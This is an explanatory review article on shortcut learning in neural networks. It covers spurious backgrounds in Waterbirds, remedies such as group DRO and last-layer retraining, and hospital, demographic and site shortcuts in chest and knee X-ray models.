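In linear regression, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of features, it is easier to separate how predictive a feature is from how easily a model can extract it. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) divide each input into a core part, which determines the label apart from noise, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core. In a picture of a boat, the core part would be the boat and the spurious part would be the blue background. They measure reliance on the background by replacing the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and checking whether the model's output still varies with the original label.

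With enough data and nothing else in the loss function, linear regression does not rely on the spurious part, apart from random error. But developers usually add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which discourages the model from fitting noise. A small example shows the side effect. Suppose the label equals a core feature x, and a spurious feature y has a correlation of 0.9 with x. Both have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 for x and 0 for y. If the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of squares, the best weights are

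0.725 for x and 0.225 for y.

Splitting the weight reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.58 and barely harms the fit, because the two features mostly agree.

If y varies three times as widely but has the same correlation with x, a smaller weight on y has the same effect, so relying on y incurs a smaller penalty. Moving y by one standard deviation then changes the prediction by about 0.30, up from 0.225, although y is no more predictive than before. Bombari and Mondelli's measure of simplicity works in much the same way. It is the largest eigenvalue of the spurious part's covariance matrix, which is the variance along its most variable direction. A plain blue background scores high because its pixels change together. When Bombari and Mondelli altered the backgrounds of boat and truck pictures to spread this variation out, the model relied on the backgrounds less.

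They also prove that, given enough data, the penalty that minimises the loss on an ordinary held-out test lies in a range where the model relies on the spurious part, and relies on it more as the penalty increases. A developer who tunes the penalty in the usual way will therefore choose a model that uses the background.

One might hope to avoid the problem by setting the penalty to zero. But Bombari and Mondelli found that two-layer networks with more parameters than training examples still used the spurious feature with almost no penalty. They explain this with a simplified network in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. If such a network is wide enough, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a penalty of

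2dμ̃²/(nμ₁²) + 2dλ/(pμ₁²).

Here λ is the penalty the developer sets, n is the number of examples, p is the number of trainable parameters and 2d is the number of inputs. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the network's activation function, the non-linear step between its layers. When λ is zero, the second term disappears but the first remains, so the network behaves as if it had a penalty even though the developer set none.

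These proofs do not cover deep networks, but some results on Waterbirds agree with them. When Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty 10,000 times stronger, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy fall from 74.9% to 24.1% with a penalty ten times stronger, but the drop was much smaller when they trained without randomly cropping and flipping the images.

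### Giving the rare groups more influence

If the training images have group labels, the simplest remedy is to weight every group equally. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues did this by drawing images from each group equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose to 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA.

Equal influence does not guarantee equal results, because some groups are harder than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, aims at the worst group directly. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss over all examples. Group DRO solves

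min over θ of [ max over g of L(θ, g) ],

where L(θ, g) is the average loss on the training examples in group g. In practice, the algorithm keeps a multiplier for each group and increases it when the loss on that group is high. It then scales each training step by the multiplier for the example's group.

Group DRO on its own did little for CelebA, where worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. The network could fit nearly every training image, so the loss was close to zero in all four groups and left almost nothing to improve. Group DRO began to work well when Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty or by ending training early. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. The same penalty made ordinary training worse, but it made group DRO effective because the network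 then had to fit some training examples badly, and the objective determined which ones.

Networks overfit small groups more than large ones, so a further adjustment adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

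### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues leave most of the network alone. The layers of an image network turn pixels into a list of numbers that describe the picture, and the last layer adds these up with weights to produce a prediction. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer.
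3. Train a new last layer on a small set of images in which all the groups are the same size.

The third step is only a logistic regression and takes minutes. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat it on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

| Method | Source | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
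| Ordinary training | Sagawa and colleagues | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Reweighting | Sagawa and colleagues | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary training | Kirichenko and colleagues | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Last layer retrained | Kirichenko and colleagues | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

The Sagawa rows differ slightly from the figures given earlier because they come from a wider search over training settings. The two results for ordinary training on Waterbirds are 11 points apart, which shows how much worst-group accuracy depends on such settings. I would therefore not draw any conclusion from the 1.5-point gap between group DRO and last-layer retraining.

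All three remedies lower average accuracy. If the birds the network classifies in use will always appear on matching backgrounds, ordinary training is the better choice. The remedies differ more on other data. On the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "never" are the shortcut, reweighting gave slightly lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO raised it to 77.7%.

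The success of last-layer retraining suggests that the ordinary network could already recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained with no mismatched images scored 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5% on the grey images, only slightly higher than the other two. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This resembles the addition of log-odds in the first section, and it explains why changing the final weights is enough.

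Much of what these networks had learned about birds came from ImageNet, the collection of more than a million labelled photographs on which they were first trained. A network trained only on ImageNet, with a new last layer fitted to balanced bird images, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. One trained from scratch on Waterbirds reached only 53.9% after retraining. On CelebA, which has far more images, a network trained from scratch reached 85.0%.

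A very strong shortcut can also prevent a network from learning the harder feature, as in the XOR proof. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a simple handwritten digit (0 or 1) in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The harder picture determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost completely. When the digit matched every time, the new layer still recovered the feature well if the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck.

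### When nobody has labelled the groups

Most of these methods need someone to notice the shortcut and record it for each image, though an approximate record can be enough. Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

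Other methods try to find the rare groups automatically. Just Train Twice (2021) trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. This works if networks learn shortcuts first, and LaBonte and Muthukumar have now proved that they do in the setting they study. Kirichenko and colleagues list the method's worst-group accuracy as 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. But its developers still used group labels on the validation set, the held-out images used to choose training settings. Kirichenko and colleagues say virtually all methods in this field do the same.

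The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful because its backgrounds are balanced. Judging by its size, it should contain roughly 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the much larger training set. Last-layer retraining also trains on the validation images. When it used only the original training images, it still reached 90.2% on Waterbirds, but it fell from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier in practice because the validation data would probably have the same imbalance as the training data.

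*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions. The tests used little data, very strong correlations and a validation set with few examples of the rare groups. Delzer and Bender ran the methods that need group labels with both the true labels and labels from SpRAy, a tool that sorts images by which parts of them influenced the model. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small groups. Choosing between models or settings was also unreliable because the validation set had so few rare examples.

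The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It makes the smallest realistic change to an image that flips the model's answer, and then a teacher checks whether the correct label has changed too. If replacing a forest with a lake switches the model's answer from "landbird" to "waterbird", the teacher labels the altered image "landbird" and the method adds it to the training set. Because the method creates the missing examples, it can work even when the original training set has none from a rare group.

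This ranking calls for caution. Bender and others introduced the winning method in earlier work, and Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training. The winning method also replaces group labels with a teacher who can judge every altered image. In an experiment, the teacher can be another model without the bias, but a developer who had such a model would hardly need to correct the first one, so in practice the teacher would have to be a human expert.

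It is less clear how far these results apply to large models trained on images and text. In their main experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues used networks pretrained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, without any text. Pretraining raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds from 6.9% to 74.9%, so broader pretraining may well help further. But 74.9% is still far below the average accuracy of 98.1%, and ImageNet also has misleading backgrounds. On nine categories of ImageNet objects, a network scored 92% with the objects on a black background and 86% with them on randomly chosen backgrounds.

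### Naming the habitat instead

If the task were to say whether a photograph shows land or water, the background would be the signal and the bird would be the shortcut. A rule that used only the bird would get the same 4,555 training images right, and the same 240 mismatched images would be the hard cases.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran this experiment by changing the labels and keeping the pictures.

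| Mismatched images in training | Naming the bird: worst group | Naming the habitat: worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91.9% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| None | 38.4% | 36.1% |

The habitat networks could classify backgrounds well. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the birds from the test images, the network trained with 5% mismatched images had a worst-group accuracy of 93.1%. With the birds present, it predicted the habitat associated with the bird instead of the one shown in many of the mismatched images.

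The results are so similar whether a network is trained to name the bird or the habitat that simplicity bias cannot be the main explanation for Waterbirds, at least for pretrained networks. If backgrounds were much easier to recognize than birds, a network trained to name the habitat would have relied little on the bird. The shortage of mismatched images seems to matter more, since performance on both tasks falls about equally when mismatches are rare and is good when they are common. The XOR problem and the two-part images are better suited to studying simplicity bias itself, because one feature is plainly harder than the other.

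## Chest X-rays: hospital and patient group as shortcuts

Hospitals leave traces on the X-rays they take, and a neural network can use those traces much as the Waterbirds networks used forests and lakes. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested it on X-rays from a patient care network in Indiana.

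| Source | Chest X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| NIH | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two training hospitals combined and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 overstates the network's performance even at the training hospitals, because its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the combined images because pneumonia was 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, and the two hospitals' images were easy to tell apart.

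### How a network can recognise a hospital

Radiology technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark the left or right side, and the token appears in a corner of the X-ray. The tokens often look different at different hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the network's prediction, highlighted the tokens.

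The model would still have been able to identify the hospital if the tokens had been cropped out. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of those regions were individually enough for the model to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the model detected subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

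Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand.

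### Ranking patients by hospital alone

Because AUC compares pairs of patients, one can calculate how well a rule would do if it ignored the picture and scored every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray. Let a be Mount Sinai's share of the pneumonia cases at the two hospitals, and b its share of the X-rays without pneumonia. The counts above give

a = 14,515/15,868 = 0.915 and b = 27,881/138,648 = 0.201.

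Now draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. The rule ranks them correctly if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, which has a probability of a(1 − b) = 0.731. If both are from the same hospital, they tie, and a tie counts as half. So

AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (1 + a − b)/2 = 0.857.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images. A similar calculation comes very close to the network's own score. Suppose a model always puts Mount Sinai above the NIH and ranks the patients within each hospital as well as the network did. Its AUC would be

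0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929,

where 0.184 and 0.068 are the shares of pairs that fall within Mount Sinai and within the NIH. The network scored 0.931.

This match doesn't prove that the network sorted by hospital, since Mount Sinai's pneumonia patients may have looked sicker. An experiment with artificial training sets is better evidence. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

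| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC of hospital-only rule (calculated) | Network: AUC at training hospitals | Network: AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the rates became more unequal, the network did better on the ordinary held-out test and worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so it is uncertain how much performance fell there. But the difference between the two tests was statistically significant in all four unequal sets and not in the balanced one.

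In the original experiment, pooling the hospitals did not seem to make the network worse elsewhere. Its AUC in Indiana was 0.815, compared with 0.756 for a network trained only at Mount Sinai and 0.725 for one trained only at the NIH, though the margins of error overlap. But a new hospital that relied on the AUC of 0.931 from the training hospitals would expect too much of the network. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia at the training hospitals, but only 23% in Indiana.

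Mount Sinai's high rate probably had two causes. Most of its X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labels were also looser, because the software that read its radiologists' reports counted a case as positive even if the report only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. How closely the labels matched the disease therefore varied by hospital, so a network could lower its loss by recognising the hospital even if all the patients had been equally ill.

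### Covid-19 detectors

In 2020, many teams built covid-19 detectors by taking positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this design with 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. With this design, the source of an image perfectly predicts its label. Group DRO could not correct for this because it needs examples that contradict the shortcut, and the dataset has none.

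DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset, whose positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain, and tested the networks trained on each dataset on images from the other. They report AUCs of about 0.99 on held-out images from the training sources, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the outside images, a loss of about half the advantage over chance. They had expected the Spanish data to be less prone to shortcuts, but its negative images came from one hospital and its positive images from several, over different periods.

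Simpler models lost as much performance. The loss also persisted when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19 in it, which makes it less likely that the models did worse because the outside cases were too mild to detect.

The team tested the side markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The network's log-odds of covid-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the probability from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image, the log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The marker therefore strongly affected the network's predictions for this pair, but the network must have used other features too.

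Better data collection would prevent the worst of these shortcuts. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every participating institution supply both positive and negative cases. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early open collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

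When the association is weaker, changes to training can help. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network for detecting pneumonia, trained so that its predictions did not depend on whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. This network did better at an outside hospital than a standard network.

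### Reading race from an X-ray

Networks can recognise patient groups as well as hospitals. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from outside the training data, although radiologists generally consider the task impossible.

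The researchers could not identify the features the networks used. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Networks trained on a ninth of each image usually did almost as well as those trained on the whole image. Some performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

The result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined heart ultrasound videos. Networks predicted age and sex well from these videos, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

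Gichoya and colleagues write that medical models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. They trained networks to predict race but did not test whether any diagnosis depended on it, so their experiments cannot establish this claim.

A diagnostic network can encode an attribute without using it in the diagnosis. Its last layer computes a score w·h, where h is the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce and w is a set of weights. The network encodes an attribute if some other set of weights, v, makes v·h a good predictor of that attribute, but the diagnosis depends on the attribute only if w·h changes with it. Suppose h has two entries, one for cloudiness in the lungs and one for age. The weights (0, 1) recover the patient's age exactly, while a diagnosis that uses the weights (1, 0) ignores the age entry. Last-layer retraining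 on Waterbirds also relied on the fact that the last layer can ignore an attribute that h encodes.

### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, propose a way to find out whether a network's unfairness depends on what it encodes. They train many versions of a network that encode the attribute to different degrees and check whether fairness changes along with the encoding. Their main example is a network that detects effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in NIH X-rays, with age as the attribute. The test has four steps:

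1. Add a second output to the network that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features as the diagnosis.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushes age out of them. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors and trained five networks with each.
3. For each of the 125 networks, freeze the features and measure how accurately a simple linear model can predict age from them.
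4. Measure how much the network's error rates vary with age, and calculate the correlation between this measure and the accuracy from step 3.

In step 4, they fit one curve to the share of patients with effusion whom the network flags at each age, and another to the share of those without effusion whom it wrongly flags. The unfairness score is the average steepness of the two curves. A score of 0.02 means the odds of being flagged change by about 22% per decade of age.

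In the original data, patients with effusion were on average about three years older than those without. Networks that encoded age more strongly tended to be slightly less fair, with a correlation of 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.67 when Brown and colleagues removed some patients to widen the age difference to 11 years, and was no longer statistically significant when they matched the two groups' ages.

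The experiment also confirms that how well a network encodes age is, on its own, a poor guide to how unfair it is. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, unfairness averaged 1.6% per decade for those trained on the age-matched data, compared with 47% for those trained on the data with the 11-year gap.

Brown and colleagues found a shortcut based on race in a network that detects enlarged hearts. They also studied a network for skin conditions that was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. They concluded that a shortcut was probably not the cause, because the network's unfairness did not change reliably with how strongly it encoded age. Acne may look different in older patients, or the training data may have had too few examples of it. However, this is weak evidence against a shortcut, because the correlation between unfairness and age encoding was 0.18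 (p = 0.07), not much lower than the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows only whether shortcut learning is statistically detectable, not how much harm it does. The test needs demographic records and enough patients in each group to measure error rates reliably. Removing information about age from the features may also remove useful information about the disease, so a change in fairness could have more than one cause.

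### Corrections that fail at another hospital

Brown and colleagues measured fairness on held-out images from the same datasets as their training images. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied fairness at other hospitals. They found that networks that encoded demographic attributes more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. Existing corrections could close the gaps on data like the training data, but the fairest networks on that data were often not the fairest elsewhere. Networks that encoded less demographic information tended to do better in new settings.

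A correction that works at one hospital can fail at another, even if the network doesn't change. Suppose that after the correction, a network detects 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones in both of two patient groups. At the training hospital, half of the cases in each group are severe, so the network detects 75% of cases in both. At another hospital, 80% of the first group's cases are severe but only 20% of the second group's, perhaps because the first group seeks care later. There, the network detects 84% of cases in the first group and 66% in the second.

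Adjusting for a particular association can overcorrect where that association is weaker or reversed. A developer therefore can't choose the fairest network for a new hospital using only data from the old one.

### Comparing the ways to find shortcuts

Heatmaps are quick to produce, and they helped Zech and colleagues find the metal tokens. They are less useful when the signal is spread over the whole image, as the signal for race seems to be. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that heatmaps had marked as important, networks could still predict race with an AUC of at least 0.67. A heatmap also shows where a network found its evidence but not what the evidence was, so a network that estimated a patient's age from the lungs could produce a reasonable-looking map. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science that a system may appear to behave well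 on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many images.

A network whose heatmap is forced into the lungs may still rely on shortcuts. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalise a network when its heatmap falls mostly outside the lungs, among other changes. The network's F1-score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.899 to 0.931. But the test images came from the same multi-source covid-19 collection as the training images, so a network could also have scored well by recognising each image's source.

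Testing on data from an outside hospital doesn't require guessing which shortcut the network uses, but it misses any shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning were in the same direction in both of their datasets, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. Treatment can create shortcuts that work almost everywhere. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs in the NIH data show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so a network can learn to find the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that it might then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Poor results at an outside hospital also don't prove that the network relied on a shortcut, because the patients may be harder to diagnose or the labels may follow different rules.

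Editing an image comes closer to an experiment. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds a disease to a real X-ray in response to a text prompt and leaves the rest of the anatomy largely unchanged. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. When Cooke and colleagues added one disease at a time to X-rays with no findings, all the diagnostic models they tested also raised their predictions for other diseases to some extent. In Ark+, the least affected of the large pretrained models, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

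This test is weakened by edits that add abnormalities other than the one requested. When Cooke and colleagues edited images to show fluid in the lungs, the radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of them, compared with 35–50% of the images edited to show other diseases. Some of the predictions counted as wrong may therefore have been right. The method can also test only the changes that the editing tool can make.

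Training on edited images improved AUC for five of six diseases on PadChest, a Spanish collection not used in training. The gain was 11 points for hernia but only one point for pneumonia. But the new network tended to underpredict one disease when another was present, probably because the editing added only one disease to each image.

Developers can run many tests at once, but the results are hard to combine. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) puts more than 20 detection methods in one software package. Three of the 13 methods it evaluated reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. On CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, six to eight of the 13 methods flagged patients' sex as a shortcut, depending on the model. Without the three unreliable methods, only three to five of ten did. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree eliminated false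 alarms on the artificial data, but it would have missed the weakest real shortcuts, which only five methods detected.

The package's definition of a shortcut causes a further difficulty. It looks for

I(E; A | Y) > 0,

which means that the network's internal features E still carry information about the attribute A among patients with the same label Y. That is a test of encoding, and Brown and colleagues showed that networks can encode age equally well and differ greatly in fairness. A positive result is a reason to run shortcut testing, not a substitute for it.

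### When a demographic cue carries real information

Some researchers object that a network may be right to use a patient's age, sex or race. Breast cancer is far more common in women, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. Brown and colleagues warn that removing such information can make diagnosis worse. Similarly, DeGrave says that when a network rates older patients as more likely to have covid-19, the shortcut is "not wrong per se".

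He worries that doctors would not expect it. A doctor normally knows the patient's age already and treats the X-ray as separate evidence. Suppose a patient's odds of having a disease are 1 to 10 before considering age, the patient's age triples them, and the X-ray itself shows nothing either way. The correct odds are 3 to 10, or a probability of 23%. If the network has also tripled its score because of age, a doctor who combines that score with the patient's age counts age twice and gets odds of 9 to 10, or a probability of 47%. The same network could be useful to someone who has only the image.

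One test that can help separate a useful cue from a harmful one is whether accuracy falls when the network encodes an attribute, such as race or age, less. For enlarged hearts, Brown and colleagues found networks that were fairer with respect to race and just as accurate as the original, so the original's extra reliance on race did not improve accuracy. For effusion, making the networks encode age less made them slightly fairer but less accurate overall, as one would expect if age carried some real information.

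The association should also hold, for the same reason, at the hospitals that will use the network. Age is likely to remain a useful cue if a disease is more common in older patients everywhere because of how the body ages, but not if older patients in the training data mostly came from one intensive care unit. Developers should test the network separately on patients who are unusual for their disease, such as men with breast cancer, because a network that relies on a demographic cue will tend to miss the disease in them even if its average accuracy improves.

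None of these checks is enough if the labels are biased. If radiologists miss a disease more often in one group, a network that lowers that group's scores will match their reports better, and the cue would look like real medical information on the first test. To rule this out, researchers need evidence of the disease that does not depend on those radiologists' judgement, such as a laboratory test or how the patient's condition later developed.

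## Knee X-rays: the same images with different labels

Patients' reports of pain are evidence of disease that does not depend on a radiologist's judgement. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict reported pain from knee X-rays, and concluded that the usual severity grade misses much of what causes pain in Black patients' knees. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) took X-rays from the same archive and trained networks to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans. Although a knee does not show what a patient eats or drinks, these predictions were also better than chance.

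The archive comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a five-site study funded by the US National Institutes of Health. It followed people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, or were at high risk of it. Participants had repeated X-rays and answered questions about their health and habits, so researchers can pair each image with many labels.

### The severity grade and the pain score

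Radiologists usually measure knee osteoarthritis with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 (no visible disease) to 4 (severe) and reflects signs such as bony spurs and a narrower gap between the bones. The grade dates from 1957. In *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, a set of slides about the pain study he co-wrote, Obermeyer notes that the original research was on coal miners in Lancashire, England, and did not mention their race or sex. The grade may therefore miss causes of pain that matter more in other populations.

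The pain score comes from a questionnaire about how often the knee hurts and how badly it hurts during activities such as straightening it fully. It runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more pain. A score of 86.1 or below counts as severe. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on average and reported severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for all patients.

Earlier studies had found that Black patients report more pain than white patients even when their X-rays have the same grade. Many researchers inferred that the extra pain came from outside the knee, from causes such as stress or social isolation. This explanation would favour psychosocial treatment over physiotherapy or surgery. But if the grade does not measure some kinds of knee damage, pain from that damage will seem to come from outside the knee.

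Obermeyer argues that a network trained to match radiologists would reproduce whatever they overlook. The alternative is to train it on what patients report.

### Training on reported pain

Pierson and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 people, each covering one knee at one visit. They trained and tuned the network on 2,877 people and tested it on the other 1,295. The network received an X-ray of both knees, flipped where necessary so that the knee in question was always on the right of the image. Its loss for each observation was

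(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)².

Y is the reported pain score and Ŷ is the prediction. The Cⱼ are 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the grade, and λ sets their weight. The radiologists' readings therefore still helped train the network, but as secondary labels.

The network's score explained 16% of the variance in the test patients' pain, compared with 10% for the grade. When the researchers sorted the scores into five bins of the same sizes as the five grades, the bin matched the grade only 49% of the time.

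They also trained a network of the same design on the grade, to check that their methods worked. It predicted the grade well, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.87, but they did not report how much of the racial gap in pain its output accounted for. Their main comparison is between a network trained on pain and human graders, so it changes both the label and the grader. The omission is probably minor, because a network that reproduces the grade so closely should account for about as little of the gap as the grade does.

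### How a score "accounts for" a gap

To calculate how much of the racial gap a severity score accounts for, Pierson and colleagues fitted the regression

pain = a + b·G + c·S,

where G is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and S is the severity score. The number b is the difference in pain between Black and other patients who have the same severity score. Without S in the equation, b is 10.6 points. With the network's score it is 6.1, so the score accounts for (10.6 − 6.1)/10.6, or about 43%, of the gap.

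| Gap in pain between | No adjustment | Adjusted for grade | Adjusted for network's score | Share accounted for by grade | Share accounted for by network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Non-graduates and college graduates | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the racial gap are 3–16% for the grade and 33–56% for the network, so the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

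In a regression of this kind, the fall in b equals c times the difference between the two groups' average severity scores. Here c is roughly 0.9, so the network must have predicted about five points more pain for Black patients than for others. The calculation is the same whether those five points come from signs of knee damage or from anything else in the image that distinguishes Black patients.

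### Predicting beer and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling trained their networks on more than 25,000 of the archive's X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. They used ResNet-18, the same network design that Pierson and colleagues used. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.63 for refried beans and 0.73 for beer. Some coverage, including a ZME Science article, calls these figures 63% and 73% accuracy, but AUC measures how well a network ranks people, not how often it is right.

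The images contain many cues to a patient's sex and race and to where the X-ray was taken. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reported that a network could identify the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy, and that patients and their outcomes differed between centres. For the later study, ZME Science lists accuracies of 98.7% for sex, 98.2% for site and 92.1% for race, though these too may be AUCs. The networks could also identify the X-ray machine's manufacturer and the year the X-ray was taken.

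Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an announcement from the researchers' own institution, calls attempts to remove the cues "only marginally successful". In it, Hill explains that a model prevented from learning one cue will learn another that it previously ignored. Health Imaging likewise reports that the models picked up other subtle patterns after the team removed differences in manufacturer and site.

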